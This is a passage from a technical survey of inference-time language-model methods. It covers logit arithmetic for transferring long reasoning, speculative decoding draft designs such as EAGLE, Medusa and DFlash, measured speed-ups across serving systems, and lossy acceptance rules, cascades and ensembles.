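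It is less obvious that a token-by-token offset could transfer long reasoning than style or format, which mostly depend on the next few tokens. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, in which they try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, with Qwen2.5-32B as the base model. The expert was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and the anti-expert was the same model before that training. They set λ to 1 and averaged results over eight attempts per problem, each limited to 8,192 tokens.

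| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH, hardest level | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B expert | 16.2 | 18.8 | 51.2 | 47.5 | 28.9 | 36.2 |
| 32B base | 14.6 | 8.3 | 57.2 | 44.7 | 36.9 | 48.3 |
| Combination | 22.5 | 19.2 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 41.8 | 54.1 |
| 32B tuned on 1,000 examples | 32.9 | 25.4 | 70.0 | 72.2 | 51.9 | 58.0 |
| 32B tuned on 800,000 examples | 45.8 | 35.0 | 76.9 | 72.7 | 55.6 | 75.4 |

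The combination beat both of its main components on all six tests, and its outputs contained the backtracking and checking that the 32B model alone almost never produced. Forcing the 32B model to continue with "Wait", or showing it one long solution, made its answers longer but not better. The combination closed 45% of the average gap to the model tuned on 1,000 examples and 30% of the gap to the one tuned on 800,000. Because a thousand examples is very little training data, tuning the 32B model directly is the better choice for anyone able to do it.

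With a 7B expert, the score on AIME 2024 rose to 35.8. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that the method benefits from stronger experts, but they don't give the 7B expert's own score, which is needed to tell how much the 32B model contributed. They also transferred the effect of reinforcement learning to a 32B model that could already reason at length. Its scores rose from 45.8 to 47.5 on AIME 2024 and from 35.0 to 37.9 on AIME 2025, less than one problem out of 30 in each case.

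The failures are typical of a model that has learned to reflect but cannot use reflection to solve problems. In one geometry problem, it lacked the key idea and repeated the same derivation for more than a thousand tokens before guessing. In another problem, it correctly worked out that a position in a game was winning, then listed it as losing and abandoned the pattern it had nearly found. The offset continues to favor more text even when the model has nothing to add.

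One problem is that the small models have to continue text they would never have written. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the expert further on 10,000 pairs of solutions to maths problems. In some pairs the small model was right and the large one wrong, and in the others the reverse, so the expert learned to correct the large model's mistakes and leave its correct reasoning alone. On AMC 2023 the score was 63.7 with both kinds of pair, but 57.2 and 51.9 with only one kind or the other. The extra training raised the maths scores by 3.7%, but it lowered the code score from 54.1 to 52.4 and ties the expert to one large model.

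Generation slowed from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second, with the three models running one after another. A fully tuned 32B model ran at 9.1.

Two other groups had tried the same idea a few months earlier. *RAST* (2025) transfers the logit differences of a small model tuned with reinforcement learning, and *ProxyThinker* (2025) does the same for models that reason about images. Both methods assume that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour that the base model is already capable of. If that is right, reasoning should transfer better than code did in the Llama 2 experiments, because the large model already has the skill and tuning only has to make it more likely to use it. The remaining gap to the fully tuned models suggests that the assumption is at best partly true.

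### Shifts that depend on the context

A constant λ gives the correction the same weight at every token, though some tokens need a strong correction and most need none. In *Adaptive Weighted Proxy Tuning*, Azim, Rahman and Mohammed (2026) criticise this rigidity and adjust the weights during generation, using models that describe images. They report that the changing weights also act as a regulariser and significantly reduce mentions of objects that are not in the picture. Zhang and colleagues likewise propose lowering λ when a model starts to repeat itself.

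Other work in 2026 avoids using a pair of small models. Because providers often withhold probabilities, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *KnowProxy*, train a small model on knowledge and reasoning that the large model writes out. Cohen and Wagner (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, learn a single list of offsets, one per token in the vocabulary, and add it to the logits at every step regardless of the prefix. They estimate the offsets from sampled responses, their rewards and the token probabilities. The exact correction under the KL-penalised objective depends on the prefix, so a fixed list can only approximate it, and Cohen and Wagner work out when the approximation is good. The fixed list still improved results on mathematics and reasoning, which suggests that part of the effect of tuning is to make certain words more or less common in all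 contexts.

*Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026), by contrast, calculates a separate shift for each prefix. It calculates how one or more training steps on an example would change the model's logits for that example, converts this change into a shift for the current prefix, and adds the shift without updating any parameters. Because the shift comes from the large model itself, the method doesn't need to assume that small and large models respond to tuning in the same way, but it does rely on an approximation of how training on one text changes predictions for another.

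## Better draft models and the speed-ups measured today

The first speculative decoding systems used an ordinary small language model to draft a single sequence of tokens. Because the output follows the target model whatever the draft model proposes, researchers could redesign the draft model without risking quality. Most of the new designs are faster because the draft model is tailored to one target model. It often takes that target's internal vectors as input, in which case it doesn't work with any other model.

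### Checking a tree of candidates in one pass

When the draft is a single sequence of tokens, a rejection at the second token discards everything after it. SpecInfer, a system from 2023, drafts several candidates for a position, each with its own continuations, and the target model checks the whole tree in one pass. Whalen, Ito and Sakamoto (2026) note in *Teaching Diffusion to Speculate Left-to-Right* that this substantially raised the expected number of accepted tokens.

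The check works because the program restricts attention, the operation through which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Each drafted token can attend only to the prefix and its own ancestors in the tree, so the target makes the same prediction there as it would if the tree had no other branches. Under greedy decoding, the program then follows the branch that matches the target's top choices.

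When sampling, the program must also change the target after a rejection. In the earlier example, with p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), it keeps the first candidate with probability 0.8. Only A can be rejected, and the correction distribution is then r = (0, 0.5, 0.5). If there is a second candidate, the program applies the same acceptance rule with r as the target. A second candidate drawn independently from q is accepted with probability 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which raises the probability of keeping one of the two to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. If the draft model excludes A from the second draw, this rises to 0.97. The second application of the rule produces a token that follows r exactly, so the final output still follows p.

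A tree requires no change to the draft model, but the target model has to check more tokens. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Speculative Decoding*. They ran Qwen3-8B at temperature 0 on the GSM8K maths problems with an EAGLE-3 draft model (explained below), using the serving program SGLang on an Nvidia H100. The speed-ups are for a batch size of 1, meaning one request at a time.

| Drafted tokens | Tokens per pass | Share of drafted tokens kept | Speed-up |
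|---|---|---|---|
| 3, in a line | 2.25 | 41.5% | 1.65 |
| 6, in a tree | 2.51 | 30.0% | 1.68 |
| 21, in a tree | 2.92 | 9.5% | 1.85 |

At a batch size of 64, the 21-token tree was slower than ordinary decoding on every workload, while the three-token line was still faster.

### Extra prediction heads

Medusa (2024) returned to blockwise parallel decoding and attached extra output layers, called heads, to the target model. The heads all use the target's last hidden state, the vector from which the model computes its next token, and each predicts a token one position further ahead than the previous head. They replace the separate draft model and so save its memory and running time, but they work only with the model whose hidden states they were trained on.

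Multi-token prediction trains such heads together with the main model. *SPEED-Bench*, a paper from NVIDIA (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026), lists DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next, Nemotron-3 and MiMo-V2-Flash among the models that include them. It also compares Qwen3-Next's built-in head with an EAGLE-3 draft model trained afterwards. With three drafted tokens, the head yielded 2.81 tokens per pass and the EAGLE-3 model 2.36. On eight B200 chips with SGLang, at temperature 0 and batch size 32, the speed-ups were 1.20× for the head and 1.06× for the EAGLE-3 model.

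Here the draft is trained with the target throughout the target's training run, so users depend on what the developer releases. The public version of GLM-4.5-Air includes only the first of its prediction modules, which was trained mainly for the next token. Serving programs reuse it for later tokens, and on science questions its acceptance rate fell from 0.92 for the first drafted token to 0.68 for the second and 0.38 for the third. Liu, Yu and colleagues still measured speed-ups of 1.3 to 1.8 times on those questions, using vLLM (another serving program) on four H100s at temperature 0 and medium batch sizes.

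### Drafting from the target's hidden states

EAGLE (2024) drafts one token after another, like an ordinary draft model, but works with hidden states, which are vectors that carry more information about the coming text than the tokens themselves. According to *Ceiling-Clipped Acceptance Histograms Indicate Stranded Speed-up in Block-Diffusion Speculative Decoding* (Wu, 2026), EAGLE predicts the vectors of the target's second-to-top layer. The target's last layers turn each predicted vector into token probabilities. EAGLE-2 added draft trees whose shape depends on the context.

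Training EAGLE on more data brought little improvement, which *EAGLE-3* attributes to the requirement that it reproduce the target's vectors. EAGLE also trained under easier conditions than it later faced. During training, every prediction started from the target's true vectors, but when EAGLE drafted a second token it had only its own approximation of the previous vector, as Zhang, Li and colleagues illustrate in their slides on the method.

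EAGLE-3 therefore predicts tokens directly, using combined vectors from several layers of the target. During training, it also takes its own earlier outputs as input, as it does when drafting. For the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna, *EAGLE-3* (2025) reports an average of 6.62 tokens per pass, compared with 4.83 for EAGLE-2 and 3.96 for EAGLE.

EAGLE's advantage over a separate draft model is greatest when the target is small. A pass through Qwen3-0.6B takes an estimated 37.5% as long as a pass through Qwen3-8B, whereas a pass through Llama-3.2-1B takes only 12.5% as long as one through Llama-3-70B. Liu, Yu and colleagues found acceptance rates on GSM8K of 81% for the Qwen pair and 75% for the Llama pair. With three drafted tokens, the speed-up formula gives 1.41 for Qwen and 1.99 for Llama, so the Qwen pair gains less despite its higher acceptance rate. For the 70-billion-parameter target,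 the separate draft model beat EAGLE in most settings. Liu, Yu and colleagues point out that the draft model was pretrained on a large corpus, while EAGLE's added layer was trained on relatively little text.

Besides sharing its target's vocabulary, an EAGLE model needs the target's hidden states, so it has to run inside the same serving system. It also needs training text that resembles what the target writes. In *Recovering Off-Policy Supervision for Speculative Decoding*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) explain why text from other models is a poor substitute when a draft model predicts several positions at once. If the training text departs from the target's own choice at the second token, every later token trains the draft model to continue a text that the target would not have written. They kept the corpus but replaced these later tokens, which serve as training labels, with short continuations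 by the target. For Qwen3-4B on an H100, this raised the average speed-up of the block-drafting model DFlash (described below) from 2.35 to 2.80 times at temperature 0.

The vocabulary requirement has become slightly looser. EAGLE-3 usually drafts from a reduced list of about 32,000 tokens to save time in its output layer. A token missing from this list has a draft probability of zero but can still enter the text through the correction step, so the output stays exact. But the drafts get worse where missing tokens are common. In the multilingual part of SPEED-Bench, about 22% of the target's tokens were not on the list.

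Developers now usually have to build a fast draft model for a specific target model, and they may have to retrain the draft model if they retrain the target.

### Drafting a whole block at once

EAGLE-3 runs its draft layer again for each additional token. *DFlash* (2026) drafts with a small diffusion language model, which can fill many masked positions in a single pass. Diffusion models usually lose quality when they do this, but here the target's check keeps that loss out of the final output. The draft model receives the target's last token followed by 15 masks, and outputs a distribution for each masked position. The program picks a token at each position and submits the 15 tokens to the usual check.

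Drafting more tokens then requires no further passes, and *MMFlash* (2026) points out that the time saved can be used to run a deeper draft model. DFlash's draft model for Qwen3-8B has five layers and about a billion parameters, according to *DScale* (2026). It depends on the target's hidden states even more than EAGLE does, because every layer receives them, as *DynaDFlash* (2026) describes.

The weakness is that the model predicts the token at each position independently of the tokens it picks at the others. If a text could continue with "for example" or "in particular", the draft may read "for particular". Whalen and colleagues tested a DFlash-style model trained for Llama-3-8B. In blocks of 16, 22.1% of the positions matched the target's greedy output, but only 11.6% were accepted, so nearly half of the correct tokens were discarded because of an earlier error in the same block. This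 model was trained with equal weight on every position, whereas DFlash itself gives more weight to early ones. When Whalen and colleagues also gave early positions more weight and made two other changes to the training objective, the average accepted length rose by 21 to 44% over their baseline.

Several successors restore some of the missing dependence between positions:

- DSpark goes through the block from left to right and adjusts each position's logits according to the token just before it.
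- DFlash-2 rescores the 16 best candidates at each position in light of the previous token, and mixes information between neighbouring positions inside the network. *H-Spec* (2026) retrained all three models for Qwen3-8B in the same way and found DFlash-2 faster than DFlash and DSpark.
- DNeo, from Sandler, Bergsma and colleagues (2026), in *DNeo*, also uses the rejected tokens. The target has already computed hidden states for them during the check, and they cover positions that the next draft has to fill.

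Another option is to check more than one path through the block. *Accelerating Speculative Decoding with Block Diffusion Draft Trees* (2026) builds a tree from the candidates that DFlash would otherwise ignore. In *PRESTO*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that the draft model's probabilities rank these paths poorly, since a word that is likely at its position may not fit the word before it. They multiply each candidate's probability by s^λ, where s is the score an n-gram model gives the candidate based on the drafted words before it. This is the product rule again, used here only to choose which candidates the target checks. PRESTO's average throughput was 1.5 times that of DFlash with a single path.

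Training also sets the useful block size. When Wu widened the block from 16 to 24 positions without retraining, DFlash's speed-up for Qwen3-4B fell by 30%, because the extra masks also disturbed the predictions for early positions. After a short retraining on about 30,000 prompts, the wider block instead gave a median gain of 5.7% across the models and tasks tested. An ordinary draft model has no such limit, because it can just draft one more token.

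### Why 6.5 became about 2

The largest speed-up in the EAGLE-3 paper is 6.47x, measured with Vicuna-13B on a single set of tasks at temperature 0 and batch size 1. The average across all sets of tasks was 5.51x for Vicuna-13B and 4.44x for Llama-3.1-8B.

Later comparisons found much smaller gains. In *Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding*, Fan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained EAGLE-3 and DFlash on the same texts. Sandler and colleagues used the official EAGLE-3 model and trained DFlash themselves. The table shows averages over several kinds of task.

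| Measured by | Target model | Hardware and software | Temperature | Batch size | EAGLE-3 | DFlash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GPU with 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, SGLang | 0 | 1 | 2.39 | 3.87 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | same | 1 | 1 | 2.12 | 3.02 |
| Sandler and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | H100, SGLang | 1 | 1 | 1.89 | 2.52 |
| Sandler and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | same | 1 | 32 | 1.10 | 1.31 |
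| Sandler and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | same | 1 | 64 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Abramovich and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | B200, TensorRT-LLM | 0 | 32 | 1.90 | not run |
| Abramovich and colleagues | GPT-OSS 120B | B200, TensorRT-LLM | 0 | 32 | 1.34 | not run |
| Abramovich and colleagues | GPT-OSS 120B | same | 1 | 32 | 1.06 | not run |

Worse drafts explain only part of the gap. The speed-up equals the tokens per pass divided by the length of a round, measured in ordinary decoding steps. For Llama-3.1-8B, the EAGLE-3 paper reports 6.23 tokens per pass and a speed-up of 4.44, so a round took as long as 1.4 ordinary steps. Fan and colleagues got 6.71 tokens per pass with Qwen3-8B but a speed-up of only 2.39, so a round took as long as 2.8 steps. Ordinary decoding had probably become faster because of better serving software and faster memory, while EAGLE-3 still had to draft its tokens one after another.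 DFlash drafts in one pass, and its rounds took 1.6 steps.

Short drafts also limit the gain in the SPEED-Bench measurements. Abramovich and colleagues drafted three tokens at a time, so each pass could produce at most four. With EAGLE-3, a pass produced between 2.2 and 2.4 tokens on average, while the EAGLE-3 paper reports up to 7.54.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also blame tests with a single request and research code that lacks the optimisations of real serving systems. Sandler and colleagues ran the same draft models in SGLang and in Transformers, a general-purpose library popular with researchers. At batch size 64, EAGLE-3 appeared to speed up decoding by a factor of 1.42 in Transformers but slowed it down in SGLang. It showed a gain in Transformers because ordinary decoding there was slow, at 1,023 tokens per second compared with 10,335 in SGLang. But at batch size 1, EAGLE-3 gained less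 in Transformers (1.40) than in SGLang (1.89). Slow software can therefore exaggerate the gains at large batch sizes, but it doesn't always do so for a single request.

Even recent results for the same draft method differ. With Qwen3-4B at temperature 0 and batch size 1, Fan and colleagues measured an average speed-up of 3.52 times with DFlash, whose drafts yielded 6.1 tokens per pass, while Sandler and colleagues measured 2.64 times and 3.5 tokens per pass. The two groups used different chips, training texts and partly different tasks, and only Fan and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning mode. A speed-up measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to the speed-up in another.

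### Large batches and high temperatures

When *DScale* profiled DFlash with Qwen3-8B on an A100 serving 16 requests at once, checking drafts with the target model took 83.3% of the processing time and drafting took 10.9%, so faster drafting can save little. The number of drafted tokens the target rejects matters more, because a busy server could have used the arithmetic for checking them on other requests. For GPT-OSS 120B with EAGLE-3 and vLLM on a B200, Abramovich and colleagues found that drafts of three tokens were best at small batch sizes and drafts of one token at large ones.

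The batch size at which drafting stops making decoding faster varies. On an H100 with vLLM at temperature 0, EAGLE's speed-up for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K was 1.73 at batch size 1 and still 1.21 at 128. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested EAGLE-3 with Qwen3-8B in vLLM on a program-writing agent. The speed-up was over 2.5 at batch size 1, but ordinary decoding was faster at batch sizes above 32. Mixture-of-experts models can benefit from drafting at larger batch sizes, because each token uses only a few of their parameters and so it takes a larger batch to keep the arithmetic units fully busy.

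Higher temperatures usually reduce the gain too. Suppose the target model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the draft model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With greedy decoding, both models choose the first token, so the target always keeps the draft. With sampling at temperature 1, it keeps 70% of drafted tokens on average because the two models' probabilities differ. When Llama-3.2-1B drafted for Llama 3.3 70B on a B200 with TensorRT-LLM at batch size 32, the speed-up fell from 1.60× at temperature 0 to 1.15× at temperature 1.

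This loss does not always occur. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K (one H100, SGLang, batch size 1), DFlash fell from 2.82 at temperature 0 to 2.65 at temperature 1, but DSpark rose from 2.43 to 2.59. Sandler and colleagues had trained both on sampled text, with an objective that mainly reduced the total variation distance from the target. They attribute the difference to DSpark's left-to-right adjustment. Without it, the prediction at each position averages over the possible earlier tokens, which does more harm when the program samples those tokens than when it always takes the most probable ones.

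### Serving systems and reasoning models

The serving programs vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM all support speculative decoding. Above a batch size of 1, they normally check a single sequence of drafted tokens rather than a tree, because trees waste too much computation. They also offer n-gram lookup, which needs no draft model. It finds an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens in the text and proposes the tokens that followed. It needs nothing from the target model, but its speed-up depends heavily on the task. It slowed Llama 3.3 70B to 0.88 times its normal speed on the varied prompts of SPEED-Bench (B200, TensorRT-LLM, temperature 0, batch size 32). But when Llama-3.1-8B edited code and the result largely repeated the prompt, lookup with five drafted tokens achieved up to twice the speed-up of EAGLE and EAGLE-3 (H100, vLLM, temperature 0).

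The rounding differences that limit the output guarantee also affect ordinary decoding. Without drafts, the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answers varied between 674 and 737 tokens depending on the batch size, and Liu, Yu and colleagues found a similar amount of variation with drafts. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the software routine that computes attention, which altered the text for 39 to 55% of prompts.

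Reasoning models write long texts, so faster decoding saves their users more time. With Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode on competition maths and science questions, EAGLE-3 achieved speed-ups of 1.64 to 1.80 times and n-gram lookup 1.50 to 1.58 times (H100, vLLM, temperature 0, medium batch sizes). Lookup does unusually well here because long solutions repeat the same variables, equations and phrases. It becomes less effective towards the end, where the model stops calculating and writes its answer.

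*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (Valluri, Nguyen and Grover, 2026) speeds up the final answer by having the model draft it before it has finished reasoning. Partway through, the serving program copies the request, and the copy writes an answer from the reasoning so far while the original continues. When the reasoning is complete, the model checks the early answer with the usual acceptance rule. The draft and target are the same model, and their prefixes differ only in the later reasoning. After the first rejection, the program can still propose later passages of the draft by text lookup, but this step is exact only for greedy decoding. In vLLM, the method reduced total generation time by up to 24.1% for models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4. It doesn't reduce the amount of computation, because the server handles two requests at once for part of the time.

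Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, return to a separate draft model and propose running it on its own chip. They adapted a small language model to five open models with 80 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and report speed-ups of up to 6.6 times for a single user at the highest reasoning effort. The speed-ups are simulated because nobody has built the chip yet.

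## Drafts that change the output, and drafts for combined models

The acceptance test that keeps speculative decoding exact compares probabilities, not meaning, so it often rejects drafts that would have worked just as well. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Tokens* that in 56.5% of the cases they studied, two reasoning models' next steps had the same meaning but the standard test rejected the draft because of its wording.

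Loosening the acceptance test keeps drafted tokens that the standard test would reject, but it changes the output. The draft-and-check procedure can also sample from a combination of models, such as an average or a contrast, in which case the output is meant to differ from that of a single model.

### Accepting plausible tokens

*Medusa* (2024) introduced typical acceptance, which keeps a drafted token v if

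p(v) > min(ε, δ × exp(−H(p))),

where H(p) is the entropy of the target's distribution and ε and δ are constants. For a uniform distribution over ten tokens, exp(−H) is 0.1, so an uncertain target lowers the bar. Medusa picks the first token of each round greedily and always keeps it, so every round makes progress. *Hydra* (2024) uses the same rule for creative writing, because the exact test keeps fewer drafts when sampling.

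*When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) points out that the right-hand side is a fixed number for a given p. The rule does not use the draft model's probabilities. In the earlier example, p was (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q was (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). With a cut-off of 0.1, all three tokens pass, so every draft sampled from q is accepted and the text follows q at that position. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Ensemble*, object that the resulting distribution is generally unknown.

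*MARS* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the acceptance test only where the target model's top two logits are close. It keeps a drafted token if that token has the target's highest logit, or if it has the second-highest and that logit is more than 0.9 times the highest. In the table, speed-ups are averages over five tasks at temperature 1 on H100 chips, and BLEU measures Chinese-English translation.

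| Target model | Speed-up, EAGLE-3 | Speed-up, EAGLE-3 with MARS | BLEU, ordinary decoding | BLEU, MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.96 | 3.23 | 29.71 | 29.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.01 | 3.49 | 30.01 | 29.76 |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.12 | 3.74 | 22.62 | 21.50 |

The loss for Vicuna is probably real, since EAGLE-3 alone, which is exact, scored 22.26. Loosening the threshold to 0.84 lowered Qwen3-32B's score by almost four BLEU points.

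The ratio of two logits is an odd measure of uncertainty. Adding 100 to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged but pushes the ratio close to one, so nearly every runner-up would pass. Even without such a shift, the same threshold allows different probability gaps at different positions. If the top logit is 20, a runner-up can pass while being up to 7.4 times less probable than the top choice. If the top logit is 30, it can be up to 20 times less probable. Song and colleagues consider this an advantage because they think the softmax exaggerates small differences. It is also unclear what the method samples from at temperature 1. Their algorithm replaces a rejected token with the target's top choice, but their discussion of the results refers to resampling from the full distribution.

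Dong and colleagues compare meanings instead of tokens. Their draft model writes whole reasoning steps, and a small network attached to each model estimates from its hidden states how likely that model was to express the step's meaning in any wording. To train these networks, they sampled many continuations of the same text, grouped those that implied one another, and used each group's share of the samples as the probability of its meaning. The program keeps a step with probability min(1, p/q), using these estimates for p and q, and otherwise the target model writes the step. With a 1.5-billion-parameter draft model, the method ran DeepSeek-R1-32B at 2.7 times its normal speed and QwQ-32B at 2.1 times.

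Even with perfect estimates, this rule would not preserve the target's distribution over meanings, because after a rejection it samples from p, whereas the exact method samples from the correction distribution. If A, B and C in the example were three meanings, the output distribution would be (0.60, 0.26, 0.14), about halfway between those of the two models.

### Speculative cascades

In a cascade, a small model generates the text and a large one takes over when a deferral rule is met. An ordinary cascade that applies the rule at every token is slow, because each handover requires a full run of the large model to produce one token. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding*, removed this delay by using speculative sampling, which works for any distribution π computable from p and q. The acceptance test, the correction step and the proof stay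 the same, with π in place of p.

In a speculative cascade, π equals q where the small model's prediction stands and p where the rule defers. The output distribution is therefore known at every token. Narasimhan and colleagues compare four rules:

- **Chow** defers if the small model's top probability is below a cut-off.
- **Diff** defers if the small model's top probability is lower than the large model's by more than a margin.
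- **OPT** multiplies that margin by the total variation distance between the models.
- **Token** judges each drafted token separately. It lets the token stand if the large model gives it at least a share ρ of its own top probability, as in contrastive decoding's plausibility threshold.

An ordinary cascade cannot use Diff, because it would have to run the large model to decide whether to run it. With drafts, the large model has already scored every position. OPT comes from minimising the expected error plus a penalty for each rejected draft. The program never rejects a draft where the rule keeps the small model's prediction. It rejects a draft with probability TV(p, q), the total variation distance, where the rule defers to the large model, so deferring causes few rejections when the models nearly agree.

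Another loosened test that fits the same scheme keeps a token v with probability min(1, p(v)/(k × q(v))), for some k below one. With a suitable correction step, it samples from max(min(q, p/k), p/β), where β is chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. At k = 0.8, the output distribution in the example is (0.625, 0.225, 0.15). The table compares this "lossy" rule with two of the cascades, using T5-small to draft for T5-large at temperature 1 with γ = 5.

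| Rule | Speed-up at T5-large's quality: translation | News summaries (XSum) | News summaries (CNN/DM) | Best BLEU within T5-large's decoding time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lossy | 1.61 | 1.10 | 1.57 | 17.26 |
| OPT | 1.95 | 1.17 | 1.80 | 18.33 |
| Token | 1.85 | 1.18 | 1.89 | 22.50 |

The jump to 22.50 owes something to truncation. For the Token rule,

π(v) = q(v) × [1 if v passes, otherwise 0] + p(v) × (the total probability under q of tokens that fail).

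With ρ = 0.5, token C in the example fails the test, and its probability drops to 0.02, although the large model assigned it 0.2 and the small model 0.1. The rule removes most of the tail, which helps translation at temperature 1 whichever model generates the text. Narasimhan and colleagues found that the rule's advantage over the others shrinks at lower temperatures. A comparison with the large model under top-k or nucleus sampling would show how much the small model contributes.

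They also paired Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. On seven of eight tasks, the Token rule matched the large model's quality with fewer rejections than the other methods, and often exceeded that quality.

### When the small model is right

A weaker model can be right where a stronger one is wrong. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Target*, measured how often this happens when a draft model and its target disagree. At each mismatch, they continued the text once from the draft's token and once from the target's. In 10.5% of cases only the draft's token led to a correct answer, and in 18% only the target's did. Both did in 41.5% of cases, and neither did in 30%.

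Their method, CoSpec, trains a third model to decide at each mismatch which model's token to keep. It kept the draft's token in 78% of the cases where only that token led to a correct answer, and in 20% of those where only the target's did. Per 100 mismatches, it therefore corrected about eight answers that the target would have got wrong and lost about four that the target would have got right. The table gives results for greedy decoding with Llama 3.3 70B as the target, averaged over one set of maths problems and two of programming tasks.

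| Method | Speed-up | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 1.00 | 90.05 |
| EAGLE-3 (exact) | 3.79 | 90.05 |
| FLy (accepts drafts it judges equivalent) | 2.63 | 89.33 |
| CoSpec | 3.96 | 91.73 |

CoSpec gains less than two points here. On GSM8K, the 70B target model solved 1,261 of 1,319 problems, and the draft model solved only 20 of the 58 it missed, so there was little room for improvement. Part of the gain may come from the extra training on maths. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B itself that training, it scored 88.2 on GSM8K, the same as with CoSpec. However, its programming score fell from 89.6 to 86.6, while CoSpec raised it to 92.1.

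The limiting case is to choose one model for each token and drop the check. Co-LLM, from *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models* (2024), trains a base model to predict the probability that an assistant model should write the next token, and uses the assistant when that probability exceeds a threshold. The training texts don't label which model should write each token, so the method treats the choice as a hidden variable. In one example, the base model writes the structure of an answer and a larger model fills in the facts. Choosing one model per token is equivalent to averaging the models' distributions with weights that are always zero or one. Because Co-LLM doesn't use drafts, the assistant must run once for each token it writes.

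These results make a reasonable case for looser rules where speed matters and the score measures what users want. But with exact verification, tests of the target model also cover the accelerated system, apart from rounding, so developers can replace the draft model without repeating them. Benchmark averages don't show this advantage. With a looser rule, the small draft model influences the output and may lack the target's safety training, so each new pair of models needs its own evaluation. The extra speed is also modest. MARS added 8 to 23% to EAGLE-3's speed-ups, and FLy with an ordinary draft model was slower than exact decoding with a better one.

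### Sampling from an average

Because the recipe accepts any π, the target can be a combination of the two models. Let m = w × q + (1 − w) × p, with drafts from q. The probability of keeping a draft is one minus the total variation distance between q and m. Since q − m = (1 − w)(q − p), this gives

α = 1 − (1 − w) × TV(p, q).

In the running example TV is 0.2, so the program keeps 90% of drafts at w = 0.5, compared with 80% when the target is p. Fu and colleagues prove that α is at least w however much the models disagree. This is because the average gives the draft model's distribution a weight of w.

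The average is also an efficient way to loosen the test. In the example, it moves the output 0.1 away from p and raises acceptance by 0.1, to 90%. No rule can reach that acceptance rate while staying closer to p. A rule that keeps 90% of drafts produces output within 0.1 of q, and q is 0.2 from p, so the output must be at least 0.1 from p. Fu and colleagues recommend the average over typical acceptance because w sets the trade-off and the distribution is known.

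The next table applies other combinations to the same two models, always with drafts from q.

| Target distribution | A | B | C | Drafts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p alone | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Average, w = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 90% |
| Product, p × q | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 89% |
| Contrast, p × (p/q)^0.5 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 69% |
| Contrast, p × (p/q) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 60% |

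Products do well here but have no guaranteed minimum acceptance rate. If p gives the draft model's most likely token almost no probability, so does the product, and the program rejects nearly every draft. Contrasts do worse because q is in the denominator, so raising a token's probability under the draft model lowers it in the target distribution. In the earlier example about Hawaii, the original contrastive rule picks "1961", which the weak model proposes only 1% of the time.

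In the standard algorithm, a target that accepts a whole draft adds a token of its own, but here that token would follow p instead of the combination. Fu and colleagues treat it as a new draft for the other model to check, so the two models take turns. Even if every draft is rejected, this takes no more model runs than ordinary ensembling. When the models were averaged with equal weights at temperature 1, the method, now called CoS, was 1.34 to 1.62 times as fast as running both models for every token. With three models, it was 1.27 to 1.85 times as fast as the plain ensemble, while drafting without taking turns was slower than the plain ensemble.

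### Choosing between two peers

Averaging the outputs of two specialist models can dilute what each does well. CoSD (Wang, Azmat et al., 2025, *Speculate, then Collaborate*) instead picks one model's token. A draft model writes several tokens, and an assistant model scores them in one pass. Where their top choices differ, the assistant's token replaces the draft's if the draft model gave its own token a probability below 0.5 and the assistant gave its token more than half that probability. A variant replaces this rule with a small decision tree trained on three examples.

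On one arithmetic question, the draft model calculated 20% of 20 as 10, and the assistant corrected it to 4. The draft model then supplied the subtotal that the assistant would have skipped. Together they reached the right answer, which neither model found alone. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks, four of them shortened.

| Models | Draft alone | Assistant alone | Average of both | Co-LLM | CoSD |
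|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Mistral 7B variants | 50.8 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 50.9 | 52.4 |
| Mistral 7B and a maths version | 46.4 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 52.2 |
| TinyLlama and Llama 2 Chat | 27.1 | 37.1 | 33.7 | 35.0 | 35.7 |

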